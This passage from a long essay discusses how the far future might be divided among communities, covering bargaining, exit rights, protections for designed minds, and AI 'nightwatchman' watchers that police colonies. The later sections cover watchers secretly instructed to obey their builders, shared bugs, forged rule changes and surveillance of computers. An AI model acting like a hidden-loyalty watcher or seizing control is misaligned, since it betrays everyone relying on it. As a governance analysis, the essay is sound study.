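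Leaving the most stubborn people out of the calculation would let the fanatics who can only just be bribed dominate the outcome. Cederborg imagines a deal that needs the consent of only two people, a fanatic who thinks half of humanity deserves punishment and an altruist who wants the average life to be better. Any deal they both accept would punish half of humanity and make the other half's lives much better.

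Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, hoped for a fallback that everyone could accept. He thought that perhaps we could treat everybody as having agreed to a world in which people respect each other's boundaries, even though they never met to discuss it. Cederborg has the same objection to this, and repeated it to Roko. Gregg would only agree to a fallback that punishes heretics, which the heretics would never accept. Asking Gregg to choose without knowing who he will be doesn't help if he keeps his values. If he has to give them up, the person who agrees is no longer someone Gregg would accept as his representative.

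Cederborg concludes that designers should stop trying to please people like Gregg. This weakens the case for boundaries less than it may seem to, because a fallback can be reasonable without being acceptable to everyone. But defenders of the fallback then have to argue that it is fair, because they can't claim that everyone has agreed to it.

### Paying to stop what a neighbour does

Roko suggested settling the remaining disputes by "simulated war on narrow issues". If A spends resources on a computation, B can stop it by giving up the same amount. Both amounts then go to waste, for instance on Bitcoin mining. People who can't bear one thing in one utopia could stop it with fewer resources than they would need to attack the whole scheme. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

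This can work as Roko hopes. If M and E split everything evenly, M's half of the distant galaxies is worth only 0.5 to it. M could burn that half to stop the wilderness in E's half, which would raise M's score from 30.5 to 50 and lower E's from 50.5 to 0.5. E would do much better to switch to robot animals first, which would leave it with 45.5, and nobody would have to burn anything.

After M has given up its distant galaxies, though, it can hardly stop anything, because the rule is based on how many resources people have, not on how strongly they object. M values the nearby resources highly, but they are a tiny fraction of what E owns.

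Cederborg's main objection is that people who don't need resources lose little by burning them. Suppose ten people who want only a long, quiet life dislike nine others, and all nineteen have equal shares. The ten can burn nine shares to destroy everything the nine have, including the computers that keep them alive. The ten then have one share between them, which may be all they need. The threat alone may make the nine obey, and then the ten keep all their shares and can threaten somebody else. They have to carry out the threat only if the nine people they target would rather die than obey.

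A majority could do it on a larger scale. With equal shares, 55% of people could burn 45% of all resources to destroy everyone else's 45%, wasting 90% of the total. Each member of the majority would keep about 18% of their original share, which could still be far more than they need, and they could use some of it to hurt the people they had ruined. Those people would then have a good reason to destroy the whole scheme, although the rule was supposed to remove such reasons.

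Protecting a tenth of everyone's share from burning would save the minority's lives, but the majority could still destroy the other nine-tenths. It would also prevent the welfarists from burning that tenth of the ecologists' wilderness. Another option is to make objectors burn ten times as much of their own resources as they destroy of others'. The 55% could then destroy at most 5.5% of all resources, even if they burned everything they owned. But someone who wanted to stop real cruelty would also have to burn ten times as much as they stopped.

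Roko's rule could also waste less if the resources went to something that both sides value. Ord describes a similar scheme called Repledge, a website set up before the 2012 American presidential election to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and send both to charity. It closed before any trades took place. However, the waste is part of what deters people from blocking a neighbour, so bullies might do it more often if less were wasted.

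### What should happen if there is no deal?

Secure domains might be a better disagreement point. If talks fail, everyone keeps their own domain, and nobody may attack another domain or destroy what it owns. The 55% then couldn't ruin the 45%. The 1% who want a hell for everyone else would have only their own 1% and no way to reach anyone else, so others would have no reason to make concessions to them.

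Groups of communities could still threaten to make a deal without the others. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a version of the Nash rule in which such a threat limits the final deal but doesn't change the starting point from which the rule measures gains. Suppose three communities can share 120 galaxies, and two of them could get 30 each by leaving out the third. An equal deal already gives each community 40, so the threat doesn't increase the pair's share.

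Secure domains don't protect Bob from Alice's threat, because she can mistreat animals inside her own domain. A floor that banned cruelty to animals would stop her. Without one, the disagreement point could include only what Alice would do if Bob didn't care. She has no other reason to hurt animals, so her threat wouldn't count, while the ecologists' wilderness still would because they want it for its own sake. But Forethought expects that some groups will be able to alter their own minds, and Alice could make herself enjoy cruelty before the talks began. An AI could use her preferences from an earlier date, although people who expected this would try to change theirs even earlier.

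Someone who sincerely objects to a neighbour's customs also loses from secure domains, because they start from a world in which those customs continue. With robot animals worth 90 to E, this makes no difference, and the Nash rule picks them even if E needs M's permission for wilderness. But suppose E likes robot animals less, so that they are worth only 60:

| If there is no deal | Share of the distant galaxies that becomes wilderness under the Nash rule | M's score | E's score |
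|---|---|---|---|
| Each side owns half of everything, and E may create wilderness | Three-quarters | 70 | 90 |
| Each side owns half of everything, and E needs M's permission for wilderness | One-quarter | 90 | 70 |

In both cases M ends up with everything nearby and E with everything distant. Their tastes don't change between the cases either, so the difference comes only from what would have happened without a deal. Both groups will think it unfair that they have to give something up, the welfarists to stop cruelty and the ecologists to leave nature alone.

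Requiring permission would also give everyone a reason to object to their neighbours, or to pretend to, since they could demand something in return for dropping the objection. With thousands of communities, that seems worse than making sincere objectors bargain for the changes they want. Giving each community secure control of its domain, with a ban on the worst cruelty, is probably the safer starting point, even though it favours people who want to be left alone over people with demanding moral views. It also disappoints anyone who expected to win a war, and they may refuse to negotiate on these terms unless someone can force them to.

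The animals are worse off than any of these parties, because they have nothing to offer and can't threaten anyone. In the original example, E switches to robots because M would lose 40 points from the wilderness. If M cared less and lost only 5, E could fill every distant galaxy with real wilderness under the Nash rule, and the animals there would suffer just as much.

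## Is the right to leave enough to protect the people inside?

A bargain between communities does little for someone whose own community mistreats her, because she usually has no part in the negotiations. Most schemes for dividing the future instead rely on her being able to leave. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes the simplest version of this view, which is that people may join a monastic order or an S&M dungeon and accept any restrictions they like, as long as there is "something like a safe word" to get them out.

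The right to leave works well for adults who came from somewhere else, know the word to say when they want to leave, and have a home to go back to. It helps people much less if they were born inside and nobody taught them the word.

### What leaving takes

Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006) distinguishes having a right to leave from being able to use it. To use it, you have to know that people live differently elsewhere, be capable of wanting to join them, afford the move, and find a community that will let you in.

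Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes Franky, who grew up in the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. In his late teens he stopped believing what its leader, Warren Jeffs, taught, and left for a nearby town. He was able to leave on his own, but he lost most of his ties to his family. Some of the sect's "lost boys" chose to leave, as he did, and Jeffs sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many of them ended up unemployed or abusing drugs or alcohol. Boys still inside may hear about this and decide to stay.

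Ben-Porath thinks a right to leave means little unless the society outside helps people settle in it. Runaway teenagers without a guardian may be unable to take a job or see a doctor, so some American states let them become legal adults early. Colleges could recruit people who have left strict groups, and the government could pay for adult education for Amish people who left school young. Ben-Porath wants the receiving society to pay for all this, because it gains a member and is the one that values choice. Another theorist, Jeff Spinner-Halev, would have the Hutterites, who own property in common, set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves.

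In a world made up only of separate domains, there may be no wider society to take in people who leave. Kukathas wants countries to admit everyone who wishes to enter, and has written that an open society outside is the most important condition for a real freedom to leave. But freedom of association lets a community turn people away, and if every domain did that, a woman with the right to leave could have nowhere to go. So an exit right also has to place a duty on outsiders, by requiring at least one domain to accept anybody, as Alexander's capital does.

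### Girls who can't realistically leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin agreed with Kukathas that the right to leave must override any right a group has. But in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that girls tend to be least able to leave the groups that treat them worst. Girls in these groups often get less schooling than their brothers, and their parents may marry them off early to men they didn't choose. The girls also learn to defer to men and to think little of themselves. By the time a woman has a good reason to leave, she may have children and no way to earn a living, and she may believe that leaving would be wicked.

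People who can't leave a group also have less influence within it. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving a group, from "voice", staying and trying to change it. Constantin points out that voice matters most in small groups, which can collapse if one unhappy member leaves. If the elders know that a young man might leave but his sister can't, they have a reason to listen to him and can safely ignore her.

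Okin therefore wanted the state to intervene inside such groups, for example in how they educate girls. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh had already called her approach "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" in a reply to an earlier essay. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as submission. This is a good reason not to guess from a person's clothes whether she is free. But finding out whether a girl went to school or married at fifteen doesn't require guessing what she thinks.

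### Which costs may a community impose?

Leaving a community always involves some loss. The political theorist Jacob Levy even argues that a culture people can leave without loss isn't really a culture. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry asked which of these losses a community may rightly impose, and divided them into three kinds.

Some costs are intrinsic to leaving. A Catholic who leaves the Church can no longer receive its sacraments, and no government could change that. Other costs are associative, meaning that they arise from other people's freedom to choose their company. Her old friends may stop inviting her to dinner, which is within their rights. Barry called the rest external costs, and thought the state should prevent them or make the group compensate her. An employer who sacks her for leaving his church, for instance, is using her livelihood to punish a religious decision.

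Property is harder to classify. Two Hutterites sued for a share of their colony's property after it expelled them. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them to protect the group's religious autonomy. If a colony can keep everything its members worked for, they may be unable to afford to leave. But if everyone who leaves can take a share, a few departures might ruin a community whose central belief is that nobody should own anything separately. A modest payment like Spinner-Halev's seems a reasonable compromise for people who can find work outside. People who exist only as software would need a larger payment, because without computing power they would stop running as soon as they left.

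Associative costs can also come from a collective agreement rather than each person's own choice. Choy explains that some Amish communities help parents keep a promise to disinherit children who leave. Poor parents have too little property for this threat to work, so in some communities all the parents agree to shun any child who leaves. A mother who secretly wants to see her son must then avoid him too. Barry's principle protects her choice if she doesn't want to see him, but it much less clearly protects an agreement that stops her from seeing him.

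Shunning may do lasting harm. In *When the Market Eats Itself*, polimetrics cites studies in which people who had left the Mormon Church or the Jehovah's Witnesses reported worse health than people who stayed. Other studies cited there link formal shunning to long-term depression. Some people may have left because they were already unhappy, so leaving may not explain all of the difference in health.

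### Who would correct all this?

Kukathas thinks Okin asks the wrong question. In his view, people are free to leave if nobody stops them, whether or not they have the education or confidence to do it. According to Mises Review, he holds that if a woman's religion keeps her at home, nobody has violated her liberty as long as she may leave. But in *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) acknowledges that the role of an exit right depends on the kind of group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave.

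Critics fear that his society would be a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase he himself quotes. His main argument is that many small tyrannies are better than one large one. An authority strong enough to reform every community could also do the same damage to all of them at once, and nobody could escape it. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and many of the officials involved believed they were helping.

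In 2008, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to Franky's sect, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Some of the women didn't want to go. Within two months, the state's supreme court ruled that taking all the children was not justified, and most went home. But the abuse was real, and in 2011 a jury convicted Jeffs of sexually assaulting two girls, aged 12 and 15. The case supports both Kukathas's fear that the state will intervene clumsily and Okin's fear of what happens if it doesn't intervene.

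It also suggests keeping the rules narrow. Ben-Porath describes Teresa, a 17-year-old in the sect with a baby whose father was apparently a relative twice her age. Officials can protect her by enforcing only the laws on sex and marriage that apply to every other teenager in the state, without deciding whether her religion has made her insufficiently independent. Norton takes a similar view of children whose parents refuse them medical care, and would let the state exercise the right to leave on the child's behalf.

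Kukathas would expect such powers to grow, and he may be right. But his preference for small tyrannies depends heavily on people being able to escape them, and the women Okin describes can find a small tyranny just as hard to escape as a large one.

### Residents made to order

Most believers, as polimetrics points out, were born into their religion and learned its values before they could judge them, whereas economists who study exit often imagine people choosing a community that suits them. Parents can't fully control how their children turn out, and even a sect as strict as Franky's failed to make him what it intended. Someone who designs minds could make sure that nobody like him ever exists.

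Roko's lonely man with a volcano lair would have companions who sincerely agree to live with him. One commenter on the proposal thinks hardly anyone would spend long periods with ordinary humans if they could have people made especially for them. If that is right, most of the future's inhabitants could be people whose neighbours designed them.

Under consent by design, a person's decision to stay is no longer evidence of how her community treats her. Suppose that half of all domains treat their residents well, and that 90% of residents stay in those domains but only 30% stay in the others. If all you know about someone is that she stayed, there is a 75% chance that she lives in a good domain. Now suppose that designers have made everyone want to stay however they are treated. The chance falls to 50%, the same as if you didn't know she had stayed. It could be even lower, because owners who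 plan to treat their companions badly have the most reason to design them this way.

The right to leave doesn't protect these companions in other ways either. Alexander's employers have to treat workers well to keep them, but the man in the lair has no such incentive because his companions will never want to go. Telling them about other domains won't change this if he designed them not to care.

Copying causes a different problem. When a valued member leaves an ordinary community, the others lose her company and her work. But if the ruler has saved a copy of her from the week before she decided to go, he can run it and keep both.

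He could also make 10,000 slightly different versions of her and let them all choose. If only 1% would put up with him, 9,900 leave and he keeps 100. He can truthfully say that every resident was free to leave, but the outside world has to find room for those who did. Ben-Porath's argument that the receiving society should pay works poorly here, since it would let anyone create people and leave others to pay for them. Spinner-Halev's fund seems a better model. Anyone who creates a mind would first have to set aside enough resources for it to live elsewhere.

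Distance can make the right to leave useless, even for people whom nobody designed. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a woman there who asked the Milky Way for help would wait about five million years for a reply. If she were software, she could travel as a signal and notice no time passing, but everyone she left behind might be long dead when she arrived. The expansion of the universe is also carrying more distant galaxies out of each other's reach, so eventually nobody could move between them. It would be better to reserve a small refuge in every settled region, which would need only enough computing power to run whoever arrived.

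### What should the floor contain?

Each of the rules that people propose helps some residents and does nothing for others:

| Rule | A wife who wants to leave | A girl who has never heard of anywhere else | A miserable companion designed to stay | A contented companion designed to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit alone | Helps if somewhere will take her | No help | No help | No help |
| Exit with education | Helps | Helps | No help | No help |
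| Ban on torture | Helps only if someone tortures her | Helps only if someone tortures her | Helps only if someone else causes her misery | No help |
| Test of how much of a life is miserable | Helps only if she is miserable enough | Helps only if she is miserable enough | Helps | No help |
| Limits on creating minds | No help | No help | Nobody creates her | Nobody creates her |

Education burdens strict communities the most, because it may persuade their children to leave. Ben-Porath would help adults who have already decided to leave, but would not make schools teach children to consider it. This burdens the Amish less, but it does nothing for a girl who marries at fifteen without knowing that any other life is possible. A short course on the alternatives and how to reach them would leave a community free to teach its own beliefs the rest of the time. Requiring one seems fair in return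 for letting parents raise children in almost any other way they like. In a chapter reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003), Barry follows John Stuart Mill in arguing that freedom to run your own life doesn't include freedom to run your child's.

Roko's ban covers only "unwanted" torture, so that masochists can do as they please, but this also lets somebody design a mind that wants to suffer. Roko admits that there is no sharp line between willing submissives and people who unwisely agree to be tortured even after a warning. A ban on all extreme pain would close the loophole, but it would also stop masochists from doing what they enjoy. A narrower rule would be that nobody may rely on the consent of a person they designed, or whom somebody else designed for their benefit. Two adults who weren't designed for each other could still do what they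 liked together.

Roko's test is how much of a life is miserable, which avoids the problem of consent. Roko thinks it matters if the man beats his companions and makes them sad all the time, but not if one of them is briefly a little sad. However, a small proportion of a long life can still be a lot of misery. Someone who is miserable for 1% of a thousand years is miserable for ten years. The man could also beat a companion for an hour a day and make the other 23 hours delightful, which would keep her misery to about 4%. The test therefore has to count how bad the worst moments are as well as how long they last.

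It would also have to specify what happens when somebody fails. The humane response to a person who is already alive is to help her, but the companion may refuse help and beg to return to the man who beats her. Officials could keep her away from him, which might make her more miserable, or change what she wants, which means redesigning her again. Stopping someone from creating minds like hers is much better than rescuing them afterwards.

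In the imagined utopia of *everything is okay*, an AI called Elua stops people from having children in the ordinary way, even if no alternative would satisfy them. It allows some substitutes, such as merging copies of two parents' minds into a new person, who can then state its preferences and agree to become childlike. This is meant to provide consent in advance, but the parents still made the person who consents. Demanding consent before anyone exists seems hopeless, and a ban on having children would be cruel to people who long for a family. A milder rule, requiring that each new person have a good life and enough resources to leave, would prevent most of the harm and burden would-be parents much less.

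None of this settles the case of the contented companion. She enjoys her life, nobody hurts her, and under a strict limit she would never have existed. Some people would still object that the man has made a person to be his servant. The floor could require makers to leave it open whether their creations will want to stay, as Nozick required for his imagined worlds. The man could then no longer count on her staying, and outsiders could again learn something from whether she stayed.

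### Whose values are these?

Every rule in the table imposes a preference held by outsiders on communities that reject it. Even the right to leave does this, since a patriarch who believes that daughters belong to their fathers loses something he cares about when his daughter leaves. Other rules may conflict with the beliefs of ascetics who regard misery as the path to holiness, or of people who believe that God has commanded them to have as many children as they can.

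A scheme with no floor wouldn't be neutral either. Suppose the patriarch locks his daughter in, and the neighbours are willing to free her. The border authority stops them, because its job is to keep domains from invading each other. It is then helping him hold her, much as the soldiers in Boston helped slaveholders hold Anthony Burns. Whoever guards that border has to take a side, and siding with the father imposes his wishes on her.

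The daughter's wish to leave, like the slaves' wish to be free, is about her own life, so outsiders who support her are only backing what someone inside already wants. The reason for dividing the future was to let people live by their own values, and the patriarch can hardly invoke it while denying his daughter the same freedom. That justifies overruling him even if he is sincere.

The argument also covers a miserable companion who never asks to leave, because her life is going badly for her, whatever her maker taught her to say about it. The argument doesn't cover a contented companion. Nobody inside the lair objects, so a ban would rest entirely on what outsiders think of the arrangement. Rules like that need a much better defence, since a majority could use the same reasoning to abolish monasteries.

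OldSteve's case gives even people who care nothing about strangers a reason to want a limit on misery everywhere. Guarding your own borders can't protect a version of you in an enemy's domain, but such a limit might, and most communities would give up very little by accepting it.

Kukathas's warning still counts against a long list of rules, because each rule gives the border authority another reason to enter people's homes. A short list of minimum protections might include a right to leave with somewhere to go, basic lessons about the alternatives, a ban on torture that no designer can get around, and a decent life for anyone people choose to create.

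Even this short list would be awkward for the ecologists. A gazelle in a lion's jaws plainly objects to what is happening, and it can't move to another planet. If the rule about decent lives covered animals, the welfarists might get by law what they couldn't get by bargaining. The ecologists could reply that on Earth they are only leaving alone animals that already live there, but a lifeless planet would have no animals unless they brought them. So the floor could allow wilderness on Earth and still forbid anyone to stock new planets with animals whose lives would be mostly miserable. How much wilderness the ecologists lost would then depend on how bad wild animals' lives are.

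## What would enforcing the borders require?

The border authority has to stop attacks, keep people free to leave their domains, and enforce the floor. Each task requires a different amount of knowledge about the people inside a domain and a different kind of force. If the floor forbids stocking new planets with miserable animals, for example, the authority has to notice when the ecologists break the rule and be strong enough to stop them.

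To stop attacks, the authority mostly has to watch what leaves each domain. A fleet has to cross open space to reach a neighbour, so a guard could wait outside without learning how anyone inside lives. To protect people's freedom to leave, the authority has to know who wants to go. A patriarch who has locked up his daughter won't pass on her request, so she needs a way to contact the authority from inside, and the authority needs enough force there to get her out.

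Enforcing the floor takes the most knowledge. The daughter can ask for help, but a gazelle can't, and a companion designed to say she is happy won't. If people live as software, a computer on which they are suffering may look like any other from outside. To enforce a ban on torture, an authority would have to be able to inspect every computer large enough to run a mind.

Each added protection therefore reduces a community's independence. The ecologists might hardly notice a guard who only stopped warships, but they would notice inspectors counting their gazelles. An authority that only stopped attacks would leave both the ecologists and the patriarch in full control of their own communities.

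### Why punishment comes too late

Punishing people after they break a law, as governments on Earth mostly do, doesn't work across galaxies, because nothing travels faster than light. If one community in Andromeda conquered another, police from Earth would arrive at least five million years later, counting the time the news took to reach them.

Closer neighbours could respond sooner, but Forethought doubts that they would. Punishing an aggressor is dangerous and takes a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather improve its own defences and let somebody else do it.

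Running a distant domain from a capital looks just as hard. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly how long a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the star nearest the sun would take more than four years. AI officials might stay loyal longer than colonial governors did, but nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

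### Can a domain defend itself?

Nobody would need an authority to stop attacks if every domain could easily defend itself. The podcaster Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would almost certainly survive.

The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser strong enough to destroy the Earth in well under a second. The victims would get no warning, because no signal could reach them before the beam did. But an attacker in Andromeda would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit stars and planets, whose positions are predictable, but it would almost certainly miss people living in billions of small habitats that kept changing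 course at random.

A projectile can steer towards a moving target, but it is slower than light. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the defender could see the launch. In that time, the defender could push it slightly off course with a laser, which takes far less energy than launching it did.

An invasion fleet must also slow down when it arrives. According to Millidge's essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the ships have to carry their own braking fuel because nobody will help them stop. If each tonne of ship needed nine tonnes of fuel to brake, the attacker would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived. Braking would also make the ships easy to see for thousands of years.

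The defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. If a projectile covered four light-years at the same speed, the people at the other end would have only about five months' warning. Living in scattered habitats also uses energy less efficiently than building around stars, and it doesn't suit everyone. The ecologists, for example, want forests on planets, which a distant laser can hit.

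Wiblin thinks attackers would usually lose more than they gained by conquest, except those who want to destroy something for its own sake. These could include people with strong preferences about what happens inside other communities. Someone who thinks a wild planet is worse than a dead one, for example, might consider burning the wild planet a success. Wiblin suggests that such attackers could often get what they want with smaller losses by negotiating, which is true if they have something the other side wants.

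Strong defences also protect people who are doing terrible things, since outsiders can't free the slaves in a domain they can't conquer. Forethought worries that a cruel civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, and that the rest of the universe could do nothing about it. If defence beats attack, whoever enforces the floor probably has to be inside each domain before it builds its defences.

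### Disasters that would reach everyone

One community might also be able to destroy all the others without conquering any of them. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) discusses dangers that could end a galaxy-wide civilisation, including self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its most stable state. If somebody tipped a small region into a more stable one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached.

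Stone argues that if many independent settlements could cause such a disaster, one of them almost certainly would eventually. If 300,000 settlements each had a one in 100,000 chance of ever causing one, the chance that none would is about 5%.

But this matters only if such a disaster is physically possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay with the best technology physics allows. A commenter on Stone's post thinks most of the dangers either depend on shaky physics or, like self-replicating machines, are ones people could defend against.

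Another commenter on the same post suggests that some people could escape in ships that leave in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. A disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch them all if the universe weren't expanding, but the expansion could carry some of them out of reach. The commenter expects the expansion to cut our small group of galaxies off from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years.

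These worries could also make people too cautious. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, rejects his picture of space as a Hobbesian war of all against all. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. But it agrees that planners should consider the risk of enormous suffering. Still, a one in four chance that a single settlement could destroy everything seems high enough to justify some precautions before anyone leaves.

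### A watcher on every ship

Forethought's plan, which builds on the *AI 2040* supplement, is to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every settlement probe to act as police. "Nightwatchman" is the traditional name for Nozick's minimal state.

Before the first launch, people would take time to decide on the watchers' design and rules. They might also wait until technology had nearly reached its limits, since it is hard to guard against a weapon that nobody has thought of. Sending the watchers after the colonists would be risky, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower them. Very slow probes and probes that can't build copies of themselves could probably launch without a watcher.

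When a probe reaches a new star, the watcher keeps itself strong enough to win any fight with the colony. It monitors industrial growth and checks that any new superintelligence the settlers build either shares the watcher's aims or is too weak to interfere with it.

Every new probe must carry a copy of the watcher. The watcher also enforces limits on racing for unclaimed territory. Without these limits, communities might burn huge amounts of energy to get their probes slightly closer to the speed of light, and those that cared most about grabbing resources might end up controlling the future.

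Inside the colony, the watcher enforces three basic rules. People must respect property rights, they may not destroy the universe, and they may not create suffering on an astronomical scale. To enforce these rules, the watcher, or someone it trusts, probably has to be able to check what the colony's computers are doing. Apart from these rules, people may govern themselves however they like.

The watchers could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run some hedonium if Andy, in Andromeda, runs copies of Earl. Andy could easily cheat, because from a distance a computer running hedonium looks much like one running copies of Earl. By the time Earl found out, he would have kept his side of the bargain for 2 million years for nothing. A watcher at each end could check from the start. Perhaps the watchers could also collect taxes for shared projects. This would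 help the galaxy owners, who would all be better off building civilisations but won't do it voluntarily.

The three rules are much narrower than the floor that residents of a domain might want. They don't include a right to leave, although a watcher that controls every departure could easily reserve a place for anybody who asked. The watcher wouldn't stop a man from beating one companion, because the rule against suffering covers only astronomical amounts of it. The ecologists wouldn't break that rule with a single planet of lions and gazelles, but they might if they filled billions of galaxies with them, depending on how whoever wrote the rule counted animal suffering.

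### What could go wrong with the watchers?

Forethought wants the expected number of watcher failures over the whole future to be far below one. If each of the 10²² stars we could reach had a watcher, each watcher's chance of ever failing would have to be well under one in 10²². Forethought says nobody could achieve perfect reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might make it possible.

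Formal verification can prove that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification covers everything its writers cared about. OldSteve's maker can torment him without breaking a rule, so a watcher that enforced the rules perfectly wouldn't help him.

If all the watchers are identical, they share any bug. Different designs would reduce this danger, but Forethought points out that each new design is another chance for a flaw. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed. Using one design means a 1% chance that every watcher is flawed, while using a hundred independent designs means a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed.

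Whether one watcher design is better than a hundred depends on what a flawed watcher does. If it lets a colony trigger vacuum decay, using a hundred designs is far more dangerous, because one failure is enough to kill everyone. If it becomes a tyrant instead, a hundred designs are safer, because the tyranny would probably affect only a few colonies in every hundred.

Some people would also find life under a watcher worse even if it never made a mistake. It might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, which could conflict with their ideas of privacy or self-government. Forethought would make the surveillance strictest for dangers like vacuum decay and looser elsewhere, since a few people avoiding their taxes would not be catastrophic.

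Another suggestion is that the watchers switch themselves off after people have settled every star they can reach, ideally once the galaxies are too far apart for a disaster to spread between them. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. It concedes that this wouldn't prevent suffering. If most people do live after the watchers are gone, they will have no floor, which makes this a poor solution for anyone who accepted the division because of the floor.

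Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the watchers would enforce only the narrow rules. It wouldn't trust any present government with that power, because technology for finding terrorists can also be used to find political dissidents.

### A watchman for Earth

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) describes a similar AI that would start work much sooner. In its scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Both know how to make one do what they intend, but each fears what the other will do if it wins. They agree to build a single AI whose job is to keep the peace.

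If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The watchman would also prevent genocide, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of any rival AI that could overpower it, but leave ordinary murders to national police.

Neyman's watchman is meant to be temporary. It would mainly keep people safe while they decided what to do next, and the major powers could then retire it, perhaps after forming a world government. Forethought's watchers, by contrast, might guard their colonies for billions of years.

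Even this limited job requires some monitoring inside the communities. An army is easy to spot from a satellite, but the watchman would also have to know what people were doing in biology laboratories and which AIs they were training. One commenter suggested using AI inspectors that would report only on weapons and then have their memories of the search wiped, which isn't possible with human inspectors. Another replied that people wouldn't believe the searches were only for weapons, and that later governments would be tempted to use even an honest system for other things.

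The watchman would also have to take sides in disputes about what counts as peace. A commenter asks what it would do if China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede. Neyman would prefer that China never invade Taiwan, but accepts that the treaty might have to allow an invasion because China might not sign otherwise. If the watchman then stopped other countries from defending Taiwan, Taiwan would be worse off than with no watchman.

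Besides guarding the borders, Neyman's watchman would prevent underhanded negotiating tactics, such as the United States threatening to draw lots of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. This would help anyone who can be threatened because they care about what happens in other communities. But as one commenter says, most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, and few countries would want to give them up.

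It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman asks us to imagine that in 1700 England had traded parts of Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. The people who signed wouldn't have known what they were giving away, and couldn't have spoken for everyone born later. A commenter thinks this rule is unnecessary because everybody today would ignore such a treaty. They probably would, but only because nobody in 1700 had a superintelligence that could enforce it forever.

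Banning war would also change what happens when any other negotiation fails, since countries that can't agree today may end up fighting. A commenter points out that what replaced war would matter a great deal. On Earth, everyone could keep the property they have, but nobody owns the galaxies yet, so there is no obvious fallback for dividing them. Countries might refuse to build the watchman until they had settled this, though Neyman had hoped to leave such questions until later.

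### One watchman or several?

Neyman suggests that if the United States and China couldn't both trust the same AI, each could build a "watchman" AI to watch the other. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman the rest of the world. The two could still disagree, for example about Taiwan, and Neyman leaves open who would decide.

One commenter fears that a single watchman would come close to global authoritarianism, and would prefer several watchmen with separate territories so that people could move to the one that suited them. Some watchmen might let people build powerful AIs or settle space without permission. The commenter sees this as an advantage because no single set of rules would cover the whole world.

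This arrangement resembles the Archipelago and shares its weakness. People can escape a bad watchman only if someone forces it to let them leave. But the arrangement would limit the damage from a tyrannical or badly designed watchman, which a single authority can't do.

Local enforcement works much worse for dangers that spread. If vacuum decay is possible, everyone's survival depends on the least careful enforcer. So it may make sense to have one common rule against disasters that would reach everyone and leave most other rules to local authorities, whose mistakes would hurt fewer people.

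### Who writes the rules?

Alexander's UniGov has an army whose generals might take a side. An AI watcher would avoid that risk, but every later probe would carry a copy of the watcher, and its builders could reserve the best galaxies for themselves or secretly instruct the copies to obey them.

To prevent this, Neyman would have the major powers agree on a written description of the watchman's duties, then inspect its training closely enough to be sure nobody had hidden anything in it. Neyman isn't sure this much openness is realistic. Even if it is, the openness would mainly protect the powers from each other. People in small countries would still have to trust that the powers hadn't written the rules to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense.

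Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean in unforeseen cases. Neyman suggests a panel of people, or an AI that works out what such a panel would agree on. Another option is for the AI to choose what the world powers would agree to in a fair bargain, weighted by their power. This might persuade the strongest countries to join, but it would favour them whenever a rule was unclear.

Changing the rules is harder still. Forethought suggests that if everyone voted for a new prohibition, all the watchers would adopt it. If officials at the centre of the Milky Way organised such a vote, the proposal would take about 50,000 years to reach the edge of the galaxy, the ballots another 50,000 years to come back, and the result 50,000 more to go out. The most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. Each watcher would also have to check that the result was genuine, because a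 forged amendment that fooled all of them could give one person control of everything.

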